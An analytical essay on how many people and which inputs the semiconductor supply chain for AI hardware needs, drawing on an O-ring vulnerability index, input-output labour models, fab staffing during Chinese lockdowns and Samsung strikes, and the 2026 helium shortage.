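Another way to study the chain is to ask which missing input would do the most damage. *Quantifying Systemic Vulnerability in the Foundation Model Industry* (Pirrone, Fricano and Fazio, 2025) presents an index for the companies that train large AI models. The index is based on the economist Michael Kremer's "O-ring" theory, named after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. The theory describes production in which inputs can't replace one another, so a failure in one wastes all the others. For example, a data centre full of chips produces nothing without electricity.

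The index covers five inputs: compute, energy, capital, talent and data. Each gets a vulnerability score V between 0 and 1, and a weight for how badly its loss would hurt. The overall index is

1 − (1 − V₁)^a₁ × (1 − V₂)^a₂ × … × (1 − V₅)^a₅

where the a's are the weights and add up to 1. Because the terms multiply, a single score of 1 pushes the whole index to 1, however safe the other inputs are.

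The scores required 15 indicators, such as Taiwan's share of advanced fab capacity and NVIDIA's share of the market for AI processors. The three economists had a language model search for the data, then checked every result by hand against the original. They used 66 sources, and the work took about 40 hours.

| Input | Weight | Vulnerability |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | 0.40 | 0.85 |
| Energy | 0.30 | 0.90 |
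| Capital | 0.15 | 0.53 |
| Talent | 0.10 | 0.54 |
| Data | 0.05 | 0.29 |

Pirrone and colleagues report an overall index of 0.82, which they call extreme, and 0.55 with equal weights. Putting their published scores into their formula gives 0.81 and 0.59 instead. They conclude that energy is becoming the tightest constraint, and that subsidies for fabs will achieve little if the grid can't power the data centres.

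The energy score is weaker evidence than it looks because it rests almost entirely on two comparisons of growth rates. AI's energy use was growing by 15 percent a year against 4 percent for world energy production, and its carbon emissions by 12 percent against 0.8 percent. The scoring rules treat any ratio above 1 as maximum vulnerability, so an industry that used a millionth of the world's electricity would get the same score if its energy use was growing by 5 percent a year. When Pirrone and colleagues dropped their least reliable indicators, both energy and the whole index scored a full 1. They took this as support for their finding, but under the index's logic a score of 1 would mean that the industry could no longer produce anything, when in fact it was expanding fast.

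In the index, energy means the electricity that data centres use, not the power that fabs, wafer plants or silicon smelters need, so the index can't show whether power is the weak point in chipmaking. The O-ring reasoning is more useful here than the scores because it explains why even the cheapest or smallest essential sites must stay on the list.

### How economists count upstream labour

Listing suppliers one by one soon becomes unmanageable, because each has suppliers of its own and some of them buy chips. Economists handle these loops with input-output analysis, which the economist Wassily Leontief developed from the 1930s on. It sorts the whole economy into sectors and records what each buys from the others. The labour needed for a given output is then

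L = l(I − A)⁻¹f

Here f is final demand, a list of how much of each sector's product goes to buyers outside the production system. A is a table whose entry in row i and column j is the value of product i that sector j uses up to make one dollar's worth of its own product. I is the identity matrix, which has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere and works like the number 1 in multiplication. The list l gives the number of workers each sector employs per unit of output, and L is the total number of workers.

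The formula comes from splitting total output, x, into Ax, which is used to make other products, and f, which meets final demand, so x = Ax + f. Solving for x gives x = (I − A)⁻¹f, and multiplying by the workers per unit gives L. The inverse equals I + A + A² + A³ and so on. The first term represents the product itself, the second its direct inputs, and the third the inputs to those inputs. Each further term adds one more tier of suppliers.

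As an example, an invented economy has two sectors, chips and supplies. Making a dollar of chips takes 40 cents of supplies. Making a dollar of supplies takes 20 cents of other supplies and 10 cents of chips, because machines contain electronics. Chipmakers employ two people per million dollars of output, and suppliers employ five. Buyers outside the two sectors want $76 million of chips.

| | Used per $1 of chips | Used per $1 of supplies | Final demand | Total output | Workers per $1 million | Workers |
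|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | $0 | $0.10 | $76 million | $80 million | 2 | 160 |
| Supplies | $0.40 | $0.20 | $0 | $40 million | 5 | 200 |

To sell $76 million of chips outside the supply chain, the chipmakers have to make $80 million, because their suppliers use the other $4 million. The suppliers make $40 million of goods, $32 million for the chipmakers and $8 million for one another. Together, the chipmakers and suppliers employ 360 workers. Counting only chipmakers' workers, $76 million of chips would account for 152, so the employment multiplier (total jobs divided by direct jobs) is about 2.4.

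TSMC's job forecast for its first two Arizona fabs implies a similar multiplier, about 2.2. The match is a coincidence, because the recipes in the example are made up. TSMC's figure also covers only "high-tech" jobs. Multipliers depend on which jobs the economist counts. A regional multiplier leaves out suppliers abroad, and one that includes jobs supported by workers spending their wages is higher.

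The 2021 study allows a rough worldwide check. Wafer fabrication accounts for 24 percent of the chip industry's value added (sales minus the cost of bought-in goods and services), equipment for 11 percent and materials for 5 percent. If each dollar of value added supported the same number of jobs in all three, toolmakers and materials companies would employ 67 people for every 100 in fabs. The real ratio is probably higher, because so much of a fab's value added goes to paying for its machines. The estimate excludes workers at power stations, mines and the toolmakers' own suppliers.

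Standard input-output tables also record what a sector uses up during the year, such as gas and electricity, but treat new machines as investment and count them under final demand. This matters a great deal for chips because a naive calculation for a fab would include the people who make its nitrogen but leave out everyone at ASML. To calculate what a fab needs to keep running in the long term, economists must add replacements for the machines that wear out each year to its inputs.

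### Why labour doesn't shrink in proportion to output

The formula is linear, so halving the demand for chips halves the estimated workforce. This is roughly right for small changes in a large industry, but not when the industry is near its minimum size. By the ratio above, a fab with 2,000 employees accounts for about 1,300 jobs at toolmakers and materials companies, but 1,300 people could not make all the machines and materials it needs. Those jobs are the sum of small shares of the working time of many thousands of specialists, who also serve every other fab.

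As in a fab, part of each supplier's workforce is probably fixed, and only the rest grows with output. If ASML cut its output by 90 percent, it would need 4,400 of its 44,000 people if its whole workforce scaled with output, about 24,000 if half were fixed, and about 40,000 if 90 percent were fixed.

Zeiss SMT's figures give some evidence about which of these is closest. Its revenue rose by 23 percent in its 2024/25 financial year, while its staff grew by only 9 percent. If staff and revenue followed a straight line, about 60 percent of the previous year's workforce would be fixed. This is weak evidence, because it covers only one year, revenue rises with prices as well as output, and companies often hire before or after they need people. Extending the line down to a handful of machines a year would be much more uncertain.

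A sole supplier probably does not need almost all of its staff to make a few machines. In early 2026, after a year of record sales, ASML planned to cut around 1,700 positions, about 4 percent of its workforce, according to Evertiq's *ASML plans 1,700 job cuts despite record 2025 result and strong outlook* (2026). It still had €38.8 billion of orders to fill and evidently thought it could meet them without those staff. A supplier that stopped improving its products could do without many more. Research and development employs 7,364 people across the whole Zeiss group, or 16 percent of its staff, and ASML spent €4.7 billion on it in 2025.

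The range of skills can't shrink much, even if the industry does. A small industry with 20 EUV machines that each last 20 years would need one new machine a year, compared with the 48 that ASML sold in 2025. Building that one machine would still take people who can polish the mirrors, tune the laser, steer the tin droplets and write the control software, and each team would need enough members to cover illness and retirement. The teams would also get little practice, because they would build only one machine a year.

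Long-lived machines can postpone the problem. ASML introduced its PAS 5500 lithography system in the early 1990s, and nearly all of those machines are still running. To keep them running until at least 2035, ASML has had to redesign electronic parts that nobody makes any more and recover lost documentation. One reason it gives for this work is that knowledge is lost as experienced engineers retire. Even a company with tens of thousands of employees and steady profits can lose track of how its older machines work. Copying a machine without its maker's help is harder still, as attempts to reproduce EUV lithography have shown.

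### How many people a technological civilisation needs

In 2010 the British science fiction writer Charles Stross put the minimum number of people needed to maintain the current level of technological civilisation at between 100 million and one billion. He was discussing space colonies, which would have to bring or reproduce everything that people on Earth get from one another.

*The True Complexity of Civilization* (2011) quotes Stross's upper bound, which is roughly the combined population of North America, the European Union, Japan, Taiwan and China's industrial zones. He left out China's farming population because he thought it contributed little. For the lower bound, he pointed to the number of specialities involved. Civil aviation alone might need half a million people, and others would have to extract and process raw materials "from crude oil to yttrium and lanthanum", according to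 the passage in Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*.

His most useful point is that a niche might need only 500 experts, but keeping up that number means training 20 new ones a year and having people to teach them. These figures imply 25-year careers. With 40-year careers, the niche would need 12 or 13 trainees a year. Either way, every niche needs someone to run a course for a very small class.

Companies do only part of this training themselves. The Zeiss group had 834 apprentices and dual-degree students in September 2025, or 1.8 percent of its workforce. If their courses last three years, about 280 finish each year, enough to replace 0.6 percent of the staff. Stross's rule would require replacing 4 percent. Universities and other employers must train most of the rest, so the count should include them too.

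Small populations may also lose skills they try to pass on. Farrell (2010), in *The Tasmania Effect*, linked Stross's question to work by the anthropologists Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson. Rising seas cut Tasmania off from Australia about 10,000 years ago, and some researchers believe its people later gave up several complex tools. On Boyd and Richerson's account, most learners do a little worse than their teacher and a few do better, and a small population may not produce enough of those few to keep a difficult skill alive. Farrell cautioned that the argument seemed to rest more on models than on evidence. Written records and computer files should slow the loss, though ASML still had to reverse-engineer its own parts.

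Stross did not calculate either of his bounds, and others in the same debate reached different figures. Crooked Timber's *A billion people would be plenty to sustain civilisation* started with the United States, added the foreigners who make its imports and the people who serve those workers, and got about 600 million. It assumed 400 million Americans, about 60 million more than there are. Like Stross's upper bound, this figure is a population that would be enough, and a much smaller one might be too.

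Stross also asked about all of modern life, but a society that only wanted chips could do without much of it, including holiday flights, fashion and hundreds of models of car. It would still need farms, hospitals and schools for its workers. Savings elsewhere would be smaller than they look, because chipmakers share suppliers with other industries. If nobody else bought steel, plastics or nitrogen, the chip industry alone would have to support the plants that make them.

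We can use Stross's training figures to estimate the population needed for chips alone. If people live for 80 years, a population of one million has 12,500 people of each age. If a fifth of each year's young adults go into specialised technical niches, while the rest farm, build, nurse and teach, that gives 2,500 trainees a year. At 20 trainees a year per niche, they could fill 125 niches. A population of ten million could fill 1,250, and 100 million could fill 12,500.

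Nobody knows how many niches chipmaking has. The 350 or so inputs and types of machine give a minimum, since most of them need several kinds of expert. If each were one niche, the population would have to be about three million. If each of ASML's 5,100 suppliers were a niche, it would have to be about 41 million. Many of those suppliers have overlapping skills, which would lower the figure, and the other toolmakers have suppliers too, which would raise it.

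The estimate depends just as much on how many experts each niche needs. If 50 were enough instead of 500, the 41 million would fall to about four million, but many skills would then be held by only a few dozen people. Stross's lower bound of 100 million therefore looks high for chips alone, but a population of a few million would require very small teams and a great deal of sharing between trades. These figures include children and pensioners. If about half of the 41 million worked, the workforce would be around 20 million, which is in the range of Cotra's guess that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions of people.

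## Fabs that ran with fewer people

Epidemics and strikes are better evidence than payrolls of the minimum crew a fab needs, because they remove people from a working fab and leave the machines in place. The most informative cases since 2020 are lockdowns in China and labour disputes at Samsung Electronics, the South Korean maker of memory and other chips. Few of these cases have figures for both the size of the crew and the output it maintained.

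### Wuhan: 300 engineers on a closed campus

Fabs try hard to avoid shutdowns. TechNode (2020), a news site that covers Chinese technology, describes two kinds. In a warm shutdown, the machines stay on and do dummy runs to keep their conditions stable, so some staff must stay. In a cold shutdown, the fab turns everything off and everyone can leave, but this ruins some of the wafers in process, and restarting could take more than a month.

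When the authorities sealed off Wuhan on 23 January 2020, Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), a maker of flash memory, kept its fab in the city running. According to Nikkei Asian Review's *How China’s Chip Industry Defied the Coronavirus Lockdown* (2020), about 300 engineers worked rotating shifts for more than a month. Many were under 30 and had expected to cover only the Lunar New Year holiday. Most worked more than 10 hours a day, and the government lifted its monthly cap of 36 hours of overtime. From February, trains made special stops in the closed city to drop off volunteers, who spent a week in quarantine before relieving the first crew.

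The 300 were about 5 percent of YMTC's roughly 6,000 employees, but that doesn't establish the minimum crew for a memory fab. The 6,000 included people at offices in Shanghai, Beijing and Silicon Valley, and the company was still building much of the plant. There may also have been more than 300 people on site. CDRinfo reported early in the outbreak that YMTC let other staff work from home but required fab personnel to come in, who normally include technicians and operators as well as engineers. YMTC published no output figure for the period.

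The number was small partly because people worked long hours. If the 300 worked 12-hour shifts every day, filling the same posts on ordinary hours would take about 750 people. The company had to send in relief within weeks.

YMTC's chief executive, Yang Shining, said the lockdown had slowed development of the company's new 128-layer chip in the short term, according to CnTechPost's *Yangtze Memory says its 128-layer 3D NAND tech will be launched* (2020). That fits the idea that a fab can do without much of its development work for a while. But in March YMTC set out to bring almost all its staff back by the end of the month, and offered double overtime pay to those who came.

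### Shanghai and Xi'an

Shanghai's 2022 lockdown is better documented. Several chip companies had their staff eat and sleep at the plant, which officials called closed-loop management. Jin (2022) collected numbers from company managers in mid-May for *Shanghai’s Chipmakers Reach 90% Capacity Amid Lockdown*.

| Site | People living on site | For how long | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTA Semiconductor, Lingang fab | Almost 1,000 | About nine weeks | Full capacity |
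| Huahong, five plants | 6,000 | Over 50 days | Uninterrupted |
| Xinsheng, a wafer maker | About 600 | About seven weeks | A record in April, 7 percent above March |

Other records broadly support the managers. The Lin-gang Special Area (2022), the district where GTA has its fab, said the plant was running at over 98 percent of capacity in late April. Hua Hong Semiconductor (2022) reported that its four fabs ran at full capacity for the whole quarter, though these can't be exactly the same plants as Huahong's five. But the district put most of Shanghai's chipmakers at around 80 percent of normal output in late April, and Jin put them at 90 percent three weeks later.

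None of the companies gave its normal headcount, so the number of people they did without is unknown. Huahong's 6,000 people come to 1,200 per plant, which is more than a skeleton crew. Xinsheng's manager described staffing as tight, yet 600 people working in two shifts produced more wafers than the company had ever made. Long shifts probably made up for some of the missing people, as in Wuhan.

Shanghai's fabs also had a lot of outside help. The city gave GTA a special pass for raw materials, finished products and supplies for its workers. HMG Supply Chain, which distributes imported parts, had made more than 2,600 deliveries to over 100 businesses across the country by 16 May. Newer plants may also need outside engineers on site. A display factory in Wuhan that had only just begun mass production still needed engineers from its equipment suppliers there, according to KrASIA's *Wuhan tech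 plants to continue operation amid coronavirus lockdown*.

The lockdown of Xi'an, which began on 23 December 2021, went worse. Samsung called in as many staff as it could to its two flash memory fabs there, but six days into the lockdown it had to cut production because people and materials couldn't move freely, according to Asia Business Daily's *Prolonged Lockdown in Xi'an*. Samsung never disclosed the size of the cut. At Micron's packaging and testing plant in the same city, staffing on the memory lines fell to half its normal level and Micron warned of late deliveries, according to 思坦's *Chinese city Xi'an's pandemic lockdown raises concern for DRAM and NAND*. Half the usual staff was evidently too few to maintain full output there, at least at short notice.

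Samsung's normal staffing in Xi'an shows that a large memory fab can run with far fewer staff per wafer than TSMC's average suggests. The company had just over 3,300 employees in the city, according to the South China Morning Post, and KED Global put the capacity of its two fabs there at 250,000 wafers a month. That is about 13 employees per 1,000 wafers of monthly capacity, a fifth of TSMC's company-wide 64. The ratio is lower partly because it leaves out people such as researchers and managers in South Korea and anybody who works at the site for another company.

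### Maintenance that had to wait

SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, has its headquarters and some of its fabs in Shanghai. In the second quarter of 2022, during the city's lockdown, the company used 97.1 percent of its capacity, down from 100.4 percent the quarter before (SMIC, 2022). It still shipped 2.5 percent more wafers because its capacity had grown. These figures include fabs in cities that weren't locked down, so output in Shanghai may have fallen.

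Management said some fabs had skipped their annual maintenance because people couldn't move around freely, and that this had kept output higher than expected. Maintenance takes machines out of production. If it stops a fab for five days, postponing it adds about 5 percent to that fab's output for the quarter, which is more than the fall in SMIC's utilisation.

Zhang (2022) reported in *SMIC's Shares Drop After China's No. 1 Chipmaker Predicts Revenue Slowdown* that SMIC had already postponed annual maintenance at some plants to the second quarter before the lockdown disrupted it. SMIC (2022) cited maintenance at some fabs as one reason for its third-quarter results. If these were the same plants, they ran for up to two quarters past the original maintenance date with no reported breakdown. Being able to delay maintenance by six months would help a fab in an emergency, but it doesn't show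 that a fab could skip maintenance every year, because seals, pumps and valves would keep wearing out.

### Strikes at Samsung

Samsung's first long strike, in July 2024, lasted 25 days and had little effect on production. About 5,000 people took part, according to Asia Business Daily's *'Real Strike' Looms as Samsung Union Grows More Hardline*, or 4 percent of the company's 125,000 employees. Many took annual leave or joined rallies on particular days, and others returned to work as they lost pay. Samsung reported no disruption, while the union claimed to have caused some without giving details, according to ABC News' *Samsung Electronics workers announce 'indefinite' strike*. Samsung should be able to spare 4 percent of its staff for a few weeks, so the strike is very weak evidence of the minimum number of people needed to run its fabs.

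Kim Yang-Paeng, a researcher at the Korea Institute for Industrial Economics and Trade, expected a different outcome if the people who operate the automated machines stayed out for a long time. In a Reuters report carried by The Express Tribune, he said replacement workers couldn't take over because the work is too specialised.

After a rally over pay at Samsung's Pyeongtaek site on 23 April 2026, many workers skipped the shift from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. Memory output fell 18.4 percent below normal, and output at the foundry lines, which make chips to other companies' designs, fell 58.1 percent. These overall figures come from the union, and Samsung declined to comment on them (Jin, 2026, *Samsung's chip output drops overnight as workers protest over pay, union says*). Losses ranged from 3.2 to 33.1 percent across the memory lines and from 42.7 to 74.3 percent across the three foundry lines (Asia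 Business Daily, *Memory Line Production Output Drops by 18%*).

Asia Business Daily attributes the gap to the products. A memory line makes a few standard chips in huge numbers, and its machines need little attention once the line is stable. A foundry line may handle hundreds of designs at once, and skilled staff have to step in at many points. This is plausible, but it is also possible that more foundry workers walked out. Nobody has published how many workers were absent from each line, so the output lost per missing worker can't be calculated.

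If the product explanation is right, a fab that made only one kind of processor would be more like a memory line than today's foundries are, and might lose far less when people left. With today's mix of products, the foundry figure matters more for AI hardware, because whichever is scarcer, logic or memory, limits how many processors anyone can build.

Wafers take months to finish, so a fall in one shift's output probably means that fewer wafers moved on to their next step. Most of the delayed wafers could catch up later, but some couldn't, because certain steps have to follow one another within a set time.

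### The crew that protects an idle fab

The union then planned an 18-day strike from 21 May. South Korean law requires workers to keep preventing damage to equipment and spoilage of materials during a strike. Samsung told the unions that this would take 7,087 people a day, a rare official figure for essential staff, as reported in The Financial News' *Samsung Electronics tells union that 7,087 essential workers would be needed* (2026). Of these, 2,396 would handle safety, including fire prevention and disaster response. The other 4,691 would protect equipment and wafers, including 2,454 in the memory division and 1,109 in the foundry division.

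That is about 9 percent of the roughly 78,000 people in Samsung's chip business. Because 7,087 is a daily figure, only about 2,400 of them would be at work at any moment if Samsung spread them evenly over three shifts. Keeping this up would take almost 10,000 people if each worked five days a week, before allowing for holidays and illness.

Samsung had a reason to overstate the number, since nobody on its list could strike, and the unions had a reason to understate it. The unions argued that weekend staffing would be enough, and the court's order referred to normal weekday or weekend levels without choosing between them, according to Kim (2026), in *‘Maintain normal levels’ in court ruling*. The 7,087 workers are there to protect the plant and would not necessarily produce anything close to normal output. Even so, needing thousands of people when production is not the aim suggests that a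 large part of a fab's minimum crew doesn't depend on output.

Samsung also reduced the workload before its staff were due to strike. From 14 May it carried out a "warm-down", feeding fewer new wafers into some lines and slowing the process gradually to keep temperatures and pressures inside the tools under control. TrendForce's *Samsung Reportedly Begins Preemptive Strike Measures on May 14* (2026) reports that Samsung removed around 15,000 wafer pods from the transport systems of memory lines at Pyeongtaek. A fab with a week's notice can therefore reduce production in an orderly way, which it couldn't do if its staff left without warning.

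Analysts expected modest losses from the strike. TrendForce's *Samsung’s May Strike Seen Disrupting Up to 4% of DRAM Output* (2026) relayed a forecast of 3 to 4 percent for DRAM, the main type of working memory, and 2 to 3 percent for flash. TrendForce's *Samsung Strike Seen Contained on Revenue Impact* (2026) reported that others considered a complete halt highly unlikely because it would take coordinated action across sites, shifts and jobs. These predictions were never tested because the two sides reached a deal about 90 minutes before the deadline, as Korea JoongAng Daily's *Samsung strike averted as labor, management reach tentative deal* reported.

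### How wafers move without people

Fabs can lose so many staff and keep going partly because machines do nearly all the carrying. In a modern 300 mm fab, wafers travel in sealed plastic pods that usually hold 25 each. Small vehicles hanging from ceiling rails stop above a machine and lower a pod on belts to a shelf at the machine's front. A robot inside the machine opens the pod, takes out the wafers one at a time and puts them back after processing. Another vehicle takes the pod to the next machine or to storage.

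Software controls where each pod goes. One program records the steps each pod has completed and the recipe for its next step. When a machine is about to become free, a dispatching program ranks the pods that could use it, based on how urgent each order is, whether the machine is already set up for the right recipe, and how long the wafers can safely wait. Freshly cleaned silicon, for example, starts to grow a thin layer of oxide in air, so it may have to reach the next machine within hours. A third program picks a vehicle and a route that avoids jams.

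A rough calculation shows how much labour this replaces. A fab that starts 40,000 wafers a month fills 1,600 pods. If each pod makes 500 trips, the vehicles make 800,000 deliveries a month, or about 18 a minute. If people made the deliveries and took five minutes over each, the fab would need more than 90 carriers at work at all times, and so a staff of over 450 to cover every shift. The 500 trips and five minutes are assumptions, but the saving is clearly hundreds of people per fab.

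Published automation rates are much less informative. Gadget Hacks, a consumer technology site, says Samsung's fabs are roughly 90 percent automated but gives no method or definition. The number might refer to wafer movements, process steps or something else. Samsung's foundry lines lost more than half their output in one night when many workers stayed away, so the number can't mean that only a tenth of the output depends on people.

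Dispatching software copes well with a single broken machine by sending pods to others of the same type, but it cannot repair the machine. Suppose that each machine runs for an average of 200 hours before it stops and needs a person, that stops happen at random, and that nobody comes. After an eight-hour shift, 4 percent of the machines would have stopped, rising to 57 percent after a week and 97 percent after a month. Production would end much sooner than that, because every wafer needs every kind of machine and some kinds are scarce. The 200 hours is only an illustration, but the calculation shows why a fab can get through a night without repairs and still depend on people within days.

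### The work people still do

Most of the remaining physical work is maintenance. Technicians scrape or wipe deposits out of vacuum chambers and replace parts that plasma and chemicals have eaten away. The facilities crew changes gas cylinders and chemical drums and responds to leaks. Many of the gases are toxic or catch fire in air, so safety rules also require trained people nearby.

After a machine breaks down, maintenance staff have to find the cause, look for damage and judge whether the wafers inside are still good, according to McKinsey's *Revolutionizing semiconductor fab operations with AI*. McKinsey estimates that AI could run many of these checks and cut downtime by 30 percent, or about 15 hours per failure. That implies a typical failure now stops a machine for about 50 hours.

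Recovering yield can take much longer. When the share of good chips drops, engineers compare the pattern of defects with the history of every machine the wafers passed through, change something, and wait for new wafers to come out. Even a planned change to a process goes through nine to 12 months of review and testing. McKinsey estimates that AI could shorten this by up to 20 percent, which would still leave at least seven months. Much of that time is spent running and measuring wafers, which faster thinking doesn't speed up.

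The same article estimates that language models could free up to 20 percent of maintenance technicians' time by finding the right page of a manual or an earlier case of the same fault. In McKinsey's typical leading-edge fab, with 950 to 1,200 technicians, a 20 percent saving would leave 760 to 960. These are a consultancy's estimates of possible gains, with no before-and-after headcounts from a named fab. They also assume that technicians keep doing the manual work, such as undoing bolts, which would require a person or a machine even if an AI diagnosed every fault perfectly.

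Mark da Silva, who leads smart manufacturing work at the trade association SEMI, doesn't think fully unmanned, or "lights-out", fabs are realistic. In Semiconductor Engineering's *AI Takes Aim At Chip Industry Workforce Training*, he says there will always be a need for "some humans in the loop". He argues partly that people will have to build and program the robots. That is a reason to expect more upstream labour, but it has little bearing on whether a fab could run without people inside it.

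Da Silva's point about older fabs is harder to answer. Fabs on mature nodes such as 90 and 130 nm often have equipment that may not fully support the newest automation, and he doubts that the whole industry will become autonomous at once. AI hardware also depends on some of those older fabs, so the supply chain could still need people to move wafers by trolley even if a company's newest fab ran without anyone inside.

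## Interrupted supplies of helium and neon

A fully staffed fab still stops if it runs out of an essential gas. Since 2014, wars have interrupted supplies of two such gases: neon, which Ukrainian companies purified, and helium, much of which comes from Qatar. The helium shock of 2026 is the better test of how long fabs can keep running through a shortage, because it removed about 30 percent of world supply within days and Qatar's supply had still not fully recovered in December.

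### What each gas does

Etching heats the wafer, so fabs blow helium over its back to carry the heat away and keep the temperature even, according to CSET analyst Jacob Feldgoise in the Associated Press report *Iran war cut off helium from Qatar* (Chan, 2026). Helium also cools EUV lithography machines and carries reactive chemicals into deposition chambers, according to Tom's Hardware's *The global helium shortage is a direct threat*. Technicians use it to find leaks as well, because its atoms fit through gaps too small for other gases. Neon could do some of the cooling, but a physicist says in Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026) that it might cost 10,000 times as much.

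Suppliers sell the purest helium as "6N", for the six nines in its purity of 99.9999 percent.

Helium builds up underground over millions of years as radioactive elements decay, and some of it collects in natural gas fields. Plants that make liquefied natural gas (LNG) chill the gas until it condenses. Helium has the lowest boiling point of any gas, so it remains a vapour that the plant can draw off and purify. DW's *Iran war triggers helium shortage, hits semiconductor supply* (2026) points out that LNG is the more profitable product. Helium output therefore depends on the gas business, and an LNG plant that shuts down also stops producing helium.

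Chip fabs use neon mainly in lasers. Most lithography machines that don't use EUV get their light from an excimer laser, in which an electric discharge makes argon or krypton combine briefly with fluorine and give off ultraviolet light. Neon makes up more than 95 percent of the gas in the laser and helps transfer energy to the other gases. Suppliers typically purify it to at least 99.999 percent. The newest fabs also need neon, because they print only some layers with EUV.

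Air contains about 18 parts per million of neon, so producing a cubic metre of neon takes at least 55,000 cubic metres of air. Neon is therefore normally collected as a by-product of separating air for other gases. Steelworks run very large air separation plants to get oxygen for their furnaces, and some of these plants also collect a crude mixture of neon and other light gases. Specialist companies then purify the mixture, often at another site.

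### The 2026 helium shock

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Iranian drones then attacked Ras Laffan, the Qatari industrial city with the world's largest LNG plant, and Qatar's state gas company halted production on 2 March. Two days later it declared force majeure, a legal notice that events beyond its control prevent it from meeting its contracts. Iran also closed the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf, so Qatar could not ship the helium it had already made.

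Qatar produced about 63 million cubic metres of helium in 2025, a third of the world total, according to US Geological Survey figures in Tom's Hardware. After more Iranian strikes on 18 and 19 March, the gas company reported damage that would take years to repair and would cut its annual helium exports by 14 percent. This figure covers only the lasting damage, and Qatar exported almost no helium while the plant was shut and the strait closed.

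Helium usually travels as a liquid, at about −269 °C, in insulated containers that cost about $1 million each. Phil Kornbluth, a helium market consultant, told Chan that about 200 of them were stuck in the Middle East. Other producers could not easily make up the shortfall at first, because they needed containers too.

Helium spot prices rose by up to 40 percent in a week, according to TrendForce's *Under Qatar's Shadow* (2026), and had doubled by 21 March. But only about 2 percent of helium is normally sold on the spot market. Most of the rest is sold under long-term contracts, whose prices rose less. The gas company Messer charged one American university about 14 percent more early in the war, and Japan's Nippon Sanso announced an average rise of over 30 percent from July, according to DIGITIMES's *China moves to build helium reserve* (2026).

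Russia imposed temporary export controls in April and China banned helium exports on 10 July, both to protect their own supplies. In *China's temporary helium export ban*, Hsiao (2026) took the ban as a sign that Beijing expected supplies to stay tight. The ban probably had little direct effect on world supply, since China is only the sixth-largest producer, according to Digital Citizen's *China's helium export freeze raises new concern for AI chip production*. By mid-July the United States was the largest supplier of noble gases, including helium, to each of Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, as Wang (2026) reported in *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan*.

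On 23 October the US Department of Energy put helium on its list of critical materials, which gives producers access to more federal finance. The government had finished selling its own helium system only two years earlier (St. John 2026, *U.S. classes helium as a critical material for semiconductors*).

Qatar recovered much more slowly than its leaders had promised. In June its prime minister expected LNG production to return to normal "within a few weeks", according to Egypt Independent's *Qatar to resume normal LNG production* (2026). Exports were still severely disrupted in mid-October, according to Cyprus Mail's *Qatar LNG exports remain severely disrupted despite recovery in Gulf oil shipments* (2026). But Sergie (2026), in *Qatar is ramping up liquefied natural gas exports as prices surge*, counted at least 20 shipments through the strait since early September. On 5 December the head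 of QatarEnergy said that two damaged LNG production lines would return between mid and late 2029, according to Varghese (2026), in *First North Field East LNG train due in first half of '27*. These reports concern LNG, so they are only indirect evidence about helium.

### Whether any fab cut output

By early November, no chipmaker was reliably known to have made fewer wafers for lack of helium. *The Chip Insider®–The Iran War's Helium disconnect update* (Hutcheson, 2026) found no measurable effect on the chip industry's sales or production ten weeks into the shortage. However, the contract chipmaker GlobalFoundries expected the shortage to reduce its profit margin by about half a percentage point in each remaining quarter of the year.

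Petroni and Orru's *Why the Middle East Helium Supply Shock Didn't Hit Chip Makers* reports that in late June, TSMC expected no significant impact, while the European chipmakers Infineon and STMicroelectronics reported no effect on production. TSMC then reported a record profit for July to September (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high*, 2026). Profit is a crude test because higher prices can hide lower output, but a record would have been unlikely if TSMC had been seriously short of helium.

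The most recent evidence is more limited. In November the chemist Sophia Hayes told Marketplace that she hadn't heard of any company shutting a plant. One of three suppliers to Polar Semiconductor, which has a fab in Minnesota, had restricted deliveries. Small fabs with fewer suppliers and less money than TSMC may have reduced output without announcing it.

One report to the contrary, from Firstpost, described Sony as the first major manufacturer to halt production amid the shortage. Neither Hutcheson nor Petroni and Orru mention such a halt, and the report is weak evidence without confirmation from Sony. The headline *Helium Shipment Disruption Begins Impacting Chip Production* is also stronger than the quote beneath it, in which a consultant said only that companies "might start slowing production".

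### Why the early warnings were wrong

Helium is essential to chip fabrication, and a third of the supply was lost, but the loss did not fall equally on all users. In March, DW warned that fabs would slow down or even halt without ultra-pure helium, and Tom's Hardware reported that they were weeks away from feeling the loss. *Intel CEO Lip-Bu Tan Warned Helium Could Choke AI Chips in June* (Zafar, 2026) reports that Intel's chief executive was still warning in June that helium could hold back AI chips.

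The ratings agency Moody's estimated 2025 world helium supply at about 184 million cubic metres and demand at about 170 million, a surplus of about 14 million (Lichtenberg 2026, *The AI economy runs on helium*). Andrei Quinn-Barabanov, who follows supply chains at Moody's, says about a quarter of all helium goes to chip companies.

| Helium, 2025 figures | Million cubic metres a year |
|---|---|
| World supply | 184 |
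| Qatar's output | 63 |
| Supply without Qatar | 121 |
| World demand | 170 |
| Of which chipmakers | About 42 |

Without Qatar, the world still produced nearly three times as much helium as chipmakers used. If chipmakers had received all they wanted, other users would have had to cut their consumption by about 38 percent, or by less if stored helium covered part of the shortfall.

Chipmakers could also afford much higher helium prices. Before the war, helium cost about $500 per 1,000 cubic feet (28 cubic metres). At that price, the chip industry's 42 million cubic metres would cost about $750 million a year, or 0.1 percent of the $791 billion of chips sold in 2025. In March, analysts warned that the price could reach $2,000, which would raise the bill to about $3 billion, or 0.4 percent of sales. A university laboratory on a fixed grant is much less able to afford such an increase.

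Suppliers also put chipmakers and hospitals ahead of laboratories and balloon sellers, according to Physics Today's *Helium users brace as shortages begin* (2026). Hayes had heard of laboratories whose allotments were cut in half. Linde said its business was largely insulated from the disruption, but it told an imaging centre in Boston that it couldn't supply any liquid helium for the time being. In Japan, some laboratories that couldn't recycle helium had to shut down instruments.

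Some of the warnings also understated how many plants could supply fabs. Tom's Hardware called Ras Laffan one of only two plants able to make semiconductor-grade helium. But Intel and Micron get most of their helium from American sources, according to Hutcheson, and Asian fabs managed to switch to those sources. Gas companies can also purify helium further after it leaves the gas field.

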